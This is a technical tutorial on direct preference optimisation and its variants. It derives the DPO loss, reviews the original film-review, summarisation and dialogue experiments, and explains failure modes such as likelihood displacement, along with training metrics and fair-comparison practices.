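# How to evaluate direct preference optimisation and related methods on harder tasks

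## What preference optimisation is and how it was first tested

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Developers apply these methods after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and tested it on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising forum posts, and replying to a single message from a user.

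Developers have since applied DPO well beyond tasks like these. According to *Lecture 6* of a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, were trained with DPO on written-out reasoning. Success at writing positive film reviews is weak evidence about reasoning, so it matters exactly what the first tests measured. Explaining that takes a little mathematics.

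### The procedure that DPO shortens

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the pretrained model to imitate good example answers. In the second, they sample pairs of answers from the SFT model and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They use these labels to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. In the third, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

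A statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the labels. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of an answer. The probability that a labeller picks $y_c$ is then

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A response whose reward is one point higher is preferred with probability 73%, and a lead of three points raises this to 95%. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable.

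If the last stage simply maximised the score, the language model could wander into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore charges a price for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers generated by the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

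The usual algorithm for this objective has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits ("clips") how far one update can move the model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO also needs a critic, an extra model that estimates the expected reward, and that this uses extra memory and computation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't need a critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's average.

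### Deriving the DPO loss

The objective above has an exact solution. Fold the penalty into the average and divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes one of minimising the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Up to a term that does not depend on $\pi_\theta$, this is the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

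A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by an amount that grows with the reward and then rescaled. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to $x$, so it is infeasible to compute.

The next move is to run the equation backwards. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the ratio of $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, that is, how many times as probable an answer is under the best model as under the reference model. The logarithm of this ratio is the answer's log-ratio. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

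$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the uncomputable term cancels. What remains is the probability of a human label written purely in terms of language-model probabilities. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, so that the ratio becomes $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, ask for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

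$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big],$$

where the average now runs over the preference pairs in a fixed dataset. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes over the reward model's job, and researchers call it the implicit reward.

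Before training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the chosen answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer a tenth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, the implied probability of the correct label is then 61% and the loss is 0.49. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift gives a probability of 91%. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model nearer its starting point, because a smaller shift is enough to reach the same loss.

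Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters. "Unlikelihood" training, a simpler baseline, raises and lowers the same probabilities without the weighting, and its summaries of forum posts degenerated into repeating the word "when".

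They also proved that the substitution loses no generality, because any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in this form, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability. The proof covers which rewards DPO can represent, but how well a real model learns from a finite set of pairs has to be tested by experiment.

### Variants and training regimes

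Four related methods often appear in comparisons with DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a squared loss that moves the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes IPO to a concern that DPO, without a separate reward model, loses a source of regularisation and can lead the model to put too much probability on single answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also needs no reference model.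 It adds a term to the ordinary SFT loss that favours the chosen answer's odds over the rejected answer's.

None of these losses specifies where the answers come from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, order the possibilities by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers.

| Regime | When new answers come in | Value of $s$ |
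|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never; the answers exist before training starts | Infinite |
| Iterative | After each full round of training on the dataset | Very large |
| Semi-online | Every few updates | 5, 10 or 100 in their runs |
| Online | At every update | 1 |

PPO and GRPO belong at or near the online end of the scale because they are derived on the assumption that answers come from the current model or a slightly older copy. DPO's loss doesn't rely on this assumption, so DPO can run anywhere on the scale, though Lanchantin and colleagues got much better results with fresh answers than with fixed ones. Fresh answers also need fresh labels, which in practice come from a reward model or a program that checks answers. The original DPO experiments were all offline.

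### Film reviews with a known reward

The film-review test was the most tightly controlled of the three. Rafailov and colleagues took the first two to eight tokens of IMDb film reviews, and the model had to continue them with positive sentiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small model even then, on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six pairs from each set of four. They used an existing sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair, and later used the same classifier as the true reward.

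Because they knew the true reward, they could plot how each method traded off reward against KL divergence. They trained 22 models, varying the setting that limits each method's divergence ($\beta$ of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO, target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO), and measured both quantities every 100 steps. DPO reached higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly and so avoided errors from a learned reward model.

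This is good evidence that DPO efficiently optimises the objective from which it is derived, but it shows little beyond that. The labels came from a classifier, so they were more consistent than human labels would be, and the task was only to write a few lines of positive film review. Each DPO and PPO run also used a different setting, so the sweep doesn't measure how much results would vary if the same run were repeated.

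### Summaries of forum posts

The summarisation task was to condense posts from the forum site Reddit, taken from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset. Stiennon and colleagues had already collected the preference labels from people. DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. DPO learned from preferences between summaries that a different, similarly trained model had written.

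There was no true reward to measure against, so each method was scored by its win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. DPO's win rate also held up better as the temperature rose, while PPO's could drop to the level of the untuned GPT-J. Training a model to imitate the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model.

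So DPO could learn from real human labels at least as well as PPO did when the same researchers ran both. The four-point gap is weaker evidence for ranking DPO above PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned $\beta$ and thought the result might understate DPO's performance. But PPO has more settings to get wrong, so its performance might be understated too.

### Single-turn dialogue

The dialogue test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations on topics from astrophysics to relationship advice. Each ends in two alternative replies and a label showing which one a human preferred. There was no standard SFT model for this data, so the team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies to make a reference model. The evaluation used only conversations with a single exchange, and GPT-4 compared each method's reply with the one the human labeller had preferred.

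In the dialogue test, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to beat the dataset's preferred replies. It matched or exceeded "best of 128", a baseline that needs much more computation because it writes 128 replies to each prompt and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The team could find no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model for this dataset outperformed the untuned Pythia-2.8B, so it used best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. The dialogue result therefore includes no direct comparison with a working PPO model.

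Later work makes the size of the gain less clear. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture that included the Anthropic data, and found virtually no benefit over SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the training mixtures and judging prompts differed. The later team asked GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, while the original comparison used only helpfulness.

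That second difference may matter a good deal. In one published example, a user wants help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The human-preferred reply asks what the essay should cover. DPO's reply continues until it reaches the length limit and describes African Americans at the time as the "dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States". GPT-4 chose DPO's reply for its detail.

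### Transfer to news articles

The team also tested the DPO and PPO models trained on Reddit posts on inputs unlike their training data, by having them summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. GPT-4 again compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%; at 0.25, DPO won 31% and PPO 23%.

DPO widened its lead over PPO, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts. Both methods scored far below their Reddit results, but the reference summaries changed along with the articles, so the drop doesn't measure lost skill. Only the gap between the methods is informative. The shift was also mild. The subject matter and prose style were new, but the task was the same and a good summary meant much the same thing.

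### Checking the judge against people

Every score so far, except those for the film reviews, comes from GPT-4's judgements. To test how far these can be trusted, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford and recent graduates or visitors, and gave each of them 25 pairs of Reddit summaries. Each pair set a summary from PPO at temperature 0 against one from DPO, the SFT model or PPO at temperature 1, where PPO's output is poor. GPT-4 judged the same pairs under two prompts. The simple prompt was to choose the summary that better covered the important points, and the "concise" prompt added that the summary should contain no irrelevant detail.

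| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, people with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which is the usual argument for using it as a judge. But PPO had the higher win rate under the simple prompt and DPO under the concise one, so the ranking of the two methods depended on a sentence in GPT-4's instructions. The team had noticed that GPT-4, given the simple prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they sensibly used the concise prompt for their main results because it tracked human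 verdicts better. People did favour DPO, by 58% to 42%, but with 272 judgments on roughly 150 pairs of summaries, sampling error alone is about six to eight points either way.

The volunteers saw only summaries, so the dialogue prompt was not checked in this way. In one dialogue example, the user asks for 7 plus 2. DPO's model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The reply that the human labeller had preferred was "11". GPT-4 chose "11" and called it accurate, so both the judge and the dataset's preferred reply were wrong on a simple sum.

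### What the first tests left open

Rafailov and colleagues left several questions open. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, and they left scaling to models "orders of magnitude larger" to others. They called for a more comprehensive study of how DPO generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with a method that trains an explicit reward model. They also asked whether a DPO model could use unlabelled data, as PPO does, by labelling its own answers to new prompts. Dialogue performance fell slightly late in training, and they did not know whether this was over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving on its training signal while its answers get worse.

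Later use has partly answered the question of whether DPO works on larger models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4 among the models that used DPO or a variant. Adoption took some months, while people worked out that DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates. This shows that DPO works on large models, but not that it works better there than the alternatives, and Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. The original evidence on unfamiliar inputs consists of four win rates on news articles, from one pair of models of the same size.

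## How the training loss can improve while the model gets worse

Anyone who trains a model with DPO can watch the loss fall, and it is tempting to read the fall as improvement. The loss measures something narrower. For each preference pair, take the gap between the log-probabilities that the model gives the two answers:

$$g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x).$$

A positive gap means that the chosen answer is the more probable of the two. Write $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the same gap under the reference model. Regrouping the terms of the DPO loss gives, for one pair,

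$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The DPO loss depends only on how far training has moved the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. It doesn't depend on whether the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, how probable either answer is, or what happens to answers outside the pair, so a model can get worse in any of these respects while the loss falls. A model of limited capacity can also get worse by reaching the lowest loss it can achieve.

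### The gap can improve and still favour the rejected answer

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference gap is −12, so the rejected answer is initially about 160,000 times as probable as the chosen one. If training moves the gap to −4, the loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(0.8) = 0.371$, but the rejected answer is still about 55 times as probable. The two answers become equally probable only when the loss reaches 0.263.

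Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the region between the reference gap and zero the "undesirable solution space". They trace it to the KL penalty. According to the formula for the best model $\pi^*$ under the RLHF objective, its gap is

$$g^* = g_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

With a reward difference of 0.8, $g^*$ in the example is −4. It becomes positive only if the reward difference exceeds 1.2, meaning that labellers pick the chosen answer more than about 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if $g^*$ is positive for every pair in the data. Otherwise, they argue, RLHF settles on a negative gap while DPO keeps increasing the gap.

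Whether DPO departs from RLHF seems to depend on how many labels each pair has, rather than on whether the reference model ranks the pair correctly. If many people label each pair and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average DPO loss is lowest at exactly $g^*$, whatever its sign. If each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit, so DPO departs from RLHF even on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that with one label per pair, the minimum of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model for any $\beta$. In practice, early stopping and similar limits on training keep the model near its starting point.

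The warning about the loss applies either way, and the situation is common. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset labelled by AI, violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The average reward difference divided by $\beta$ was only 0.20, while the reference gap had a standard deviation of about 47. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs on which the reference model gave the rejected answer the higher probability. The average reward difference itself was 0.02, which would mean that labellers picked the chosen answer 50.5% of the time. This suggests that the rewards were not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Some of these rankings are also less alarming than they look, because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. A long chosen answer can rank below a short rejected one even if each of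 its tokens is likely.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO rarely reverses a ranking that starts out wrong. Many leading models ranked the chosen answer higher 19 to 59 percentage points less often than a perfect optimiser of the same objective would. DPO's updates shrink as a pair's ranking improves, which helps to explain why wrong rankings persist. Each pair's update is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}))$, which is 0.5 when training starts. By the time the gap reaches zero, the weight has fallen to 0.23 in the example above, and to below 0.01 for a pair with a reference gap of −47.

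To fix this, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts a margin inside $\sigma$ so that the loss stays high until the gap has moved further. The margin is a constant $\gamma$ times the sum of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the two answers, and they prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the best model's gap positive on every training pair. But for an answer with log-probability −50, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so on whole answers the margin would be far larger than the other terms inside $\sigma$ unless it were rescaled.

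CPO was tested on a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly on benchmarks where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. On one of these, Arena-Hard, CPO had a win rate of 32.6%, against 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO, though the 90% confidence intervals of CPO and SimPO overlap. The difference was larger when the reference model had been deliberately damaged by fine-tuning it on rejected answers. With that model, CPO had length-adjusted win rates of 24% to 28% on AlpacaEval 2, against 15% to 17% for DPO. In another test, with an undamaged reference model, every negative reference gap was raised to zero before running ordinary DPO. This scored 24%, against 34% for CPO, so removing the negative targets can't be the whole reason CPO does better.

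### Both answers can lose probability

Suppose that $\beta$ is still 0.1 and that both answers have a log-probability of −50 under the reference model. Training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability to −55 and the rejected one's to −65. The gap grows from 0 to 10, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, and the model now ranks the pair correctly. But the chosen answer is about 150 times less probable than before training.

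Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls. Researchers often observe it, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for it. The lost probability has to go to other answers. The displacement is benign if those are as good as the chosen answer, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

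"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) used a very simple setting to produce catastrophic likelihood displacement, in which probability moves from the preferred response to one with the opposite meaning. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, the paper ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this with ten different prompts. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the interplay of many training examples or the preceding SFT stage. Here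 it occurred with only one training example, and also in models that had skipped SFT.

The explanation lies in the model's last layer, which holds a vector for every token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the model's internal representation of the text so far. A DPO update moves this representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and tokens whose vectors point most nearly in that direction gain the most. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the two vectors are similar, so the subtraction cancels much of what makes "No" a negative answer, and the difference that remains can point towards "Yes".

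For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score should mean more displacement. To check, they sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers gained probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested in earlier work, did not predict displacement.

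The most serious result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers each to unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and ran DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly raising the probability of one refusal relative to another, and probability shifted to answers that complied.

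Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the chosen answer's probability, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Filtering requires discarding most of the data, since keeping much more than 15% of the pairs brought the problem back. The evidence that filtering works comes from two small models and one task on which good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following.

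*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and observes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. Probability taken from a correct solution is therefore likely to go to a wrong one. Two worked solutions that differ in a single step may also be the kind of similar pair that causes displacement. This does not prove that displacement caused the declines those papers report.

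*ACPO* (2026), which proposes a repair for models that handle images and text, describes a DPO run in which the chosen answers' implicit reward rose, then fell to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. The paper treats this as likelihood displacement. But an implicit reward above zero means that an answer is still more probable than under the reference model, so the run doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition if training started from the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives a clearer case in Pythia-410M, a very small model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable, while probability concentrated on outputs that were already highly probable.

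### Unlimited data can still lead to the wrong model

The derivation of DPO assumes the model can give any probability to every answer. A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong, using an example small enough to work through by hand.

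There are three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each answer a probability of one third. The model can't raise the probability of A without lowering the probability of B.

Now suppose almost all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. Labellers prefer A in 73% of them, as the one-point reward difference implies. The implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by $\beta\theta$, so the DPO loss is lowest near $\beta\theta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, this gives $\theta = 0.1$.

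| Answer | True reward | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| B | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| C | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% |

The best answer has become the least probable, and the average reward has dropped from 2.00 to 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have moved $\theta$ the other way, because it averages the reward over the model's own answers, where B counts as much as A. DPO weights each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset. If A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once A–C comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as common as either. Collecting more data in the same proportions or using a better optimiser doesn't help.

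A model with one parameter for three answers is an extreme case, and Gopalan and colleagues assume a large $\beta$ in their general analysis, which keeps the model close to the reference. It is an open question how often language models with billions of weights have this problem.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an extra trainable number to the loss for each answer in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the model can't express, and a penalty restricts them to changes that wouldn't alter the RLHF solution. The main tests used three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions from many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 started at 25.4% accuracy. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from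 38.1% to 32.6%. IPO and DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises drops in the chosen answer's probability, reached about 32% and 33%. AuxDPO's gain is large, but the comparison doesn't include RLHF, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution as the theory predicts. Many of the other tests scored whether the model gave the better of two supplied answers the higher probability, which is weak evidence about the answers it would write.

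### Probability can move to answers outside the data

An answer with a log-probability of −50 has about two chances in $10^{22}$ of being generated. Nearly all of the model's probability therefore lies outside any given preference pair from the start, and the DPO loss has no term that measures how training redistributes it among other answers.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, put this in the form of a theorem. Every model that PPO can arrive at by maximising a reward model fitted to the preference data also minimises the DPO loss, but some models that minimise the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. Their proof uses three answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the dataset holds one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for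 these two answers, the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right).$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of the rejected answer, $b$, is 0 and the probability of the preferred answer, $a$, is positive. The probabilities (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) therefore give the same loss as (1, 0, 0), although 90% of the model's answers would be ones that nobody has compared with any other. PPO can't produce this model, because the KL penalty is infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer to which the reference model gives none.

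The proof depends heavily on that zero, but real language models give every answer some probability, as the original analysis of DPO assumes. The theorem also covers only which solutions exist, not which one training will find. A synthetic experiment by Xu and colleagues gives better evidence of what training finds. They trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, using preferences that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model trained for PPO also scored answers outside its data too highly, but PPO still learned the best policy. PPO computes its KL penalty on answers the model generates, so it penalises drift towards unfamiliar answers as soon as the model starts to produce them.

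A test with real data supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues ran DPO on safety preferences, starting from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions, and 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. The figure was 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the preference dataset, which made its own answers more like the data. Extra training on safe answers would probably have helped anyway, so the closer match may not explain the whole improvement. Their offline DPO model also solved none of the hard programming problems they tested it on.

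Hu and colleagues propose an offline fix called EXPO. One version of its loss has two parts. The first directly pushes the chosen answer's probability above the rejected answer's, without comparing either to the reference model. The second keeps up the probability of answers sampled from the reference model, which discourages the model from shifting probability to other answers. They motivate EXPO with a proof that if the reference model already matches human preferences on some prompts, DPO, IPO and similar losses can't improve the model on other prompts without changing its behaviour on those. The RLHF objective has the same property, since it always shifts probability towards higher rewards. On toy problems with three answers, EXPO behaved as the theory predicts. With Pythia-2.8B, it had higher GPT-4 win rates than DPO and IPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and on film reviews, so the main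 tests barely went beyond the original DPO tasks.

### What to log during training

A few measurements that take little compute catch most of these failures before a full evaluation. They should be made on held-out prompts and preference pairs at regular intervals, starting before the first update.

| Quantity | How to compute it | What a bad value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen and rejected answers, separately | Average over pairs, as totals and per token | Both answers are losing probability |
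| Ranking accuracy relative to the reference model | Share of pairs with $g_\theta > g_{\text{ref}}$ | Training isn't fitting the labels |
| Ranking accuracy without the reference model | Share of pairs with $g_\theta > 0$ | The model still favours rejected answers |
| KL divergence | Average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over newly generated answers | The model is drifting away from the reference model |
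| Length | Tokens per new answer, and share cut off at the limit | Answers are growing, or no longer end properly |

The two accuracies are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a widely used DPO trainer, lists a metric called "rewards/accuracies" that compares the implicit rewards of the two answers, so it measures accuracy relative to the reference model. For the pair whose gap moved from −12 to −4, this metric is 100%, while accuracy without the reference model is zero. The trainer also records the average implicit reward of the chosen answers. For the pair in which both answers lost probability, that reward is −0.5. The negative sign shows that the chosen answer became less likely, even though the margin between the two rewards looks good at 1.0.

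Accuracy averaged over the whole dataset can hide the capacity problem. Suppose that in the three-answer example, 90% of the comparisons are between A and C and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds. The trained model, which ranks B last, would match about 68% of the labels. Even the correct ranking would match only about 74%, because labellers don't always pick the better answer. The gap is small, so the average gives little sign that B is falling. Splitting the accuracy by the source and type of pair helps, provided that the held-out set includes enough comparisons involving the best answers. It is also necessary to score newly generated answers, which is a more direct check, because a model that ranks pairs well can still write poor answers.

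KL divergence also has to be measured on new answers from the model, because averaging the log-ratio over the stored pairs misses what the model now writes instead. Even then, it shows how far the model has drifted, not whether its answers have improved, so a rise is a reason to read some of them. It also adds up over tokens, so a model can double its KL divergence just by writing answers twice as long. Reporting it per token as well as per answer separates the effect of length from the drift per token.

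## Setting up a fair comparison on tasks of suitable difficulty

To show that one method beats another, an evaluator needs runs that differ only in the method and a task on which a better method would score higher. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) reran eight preference losses under the same conditions and found that the advantages claimed for newer losses often disappeared. The remaining differences depended on how hard the task was for the model.

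### The starting model and the SFT stage

ORPO was designed to need no separate SFT stage, because its loss already includes an SFT term. Comparing it with DPO as published therefore compares two pipelines as well as two losses. With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, one-stage ORPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% for DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues started ORPO from the same kind of SFT model as DPO and dropped the SFT term from its loss, its win rate rose to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's.

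The same change improved aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), another one-stage loss, only from 14.5% to 16.4%. Starting from the SFT model but keeping the SFT term in the loss made both methods worse than their one-stage versions.

The amount of SFT data can also change the ranking. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues, then trained each resulting model with every loss. About 10% of the data was enough for every loss to reach at least 95% of its full-data score. With only 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it came last of the eight with the full data. Two careful evaluations could therefore produce opposite rankings of the same losses because one started from a weaker SFT model.

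Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, varied the starting point more drastically. They ran DPO, IPO, KTO and contrastive preference optimisation from three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which were pretrained, SFT and ready-made instruction-tuned. Contrastive preference optimisation is a different method from the constrained preference optimisation described earlier, though both are abbreviated CPO. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the four methods scored 62.3% to 63.1% from the pretrained model and 59.1% to 59.9% from the SFT model. Starting from the SFT model instead of the pretrained one lowered each method's score by about three points, which is more than the gap of less than one point between methods with the same starting point.

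Skipping SFT had a different effect on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10. Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored below the SFT model, but KTO and contrastive preference optimisation matched it. The best starting point therefore depends on both the method and the benchmark.

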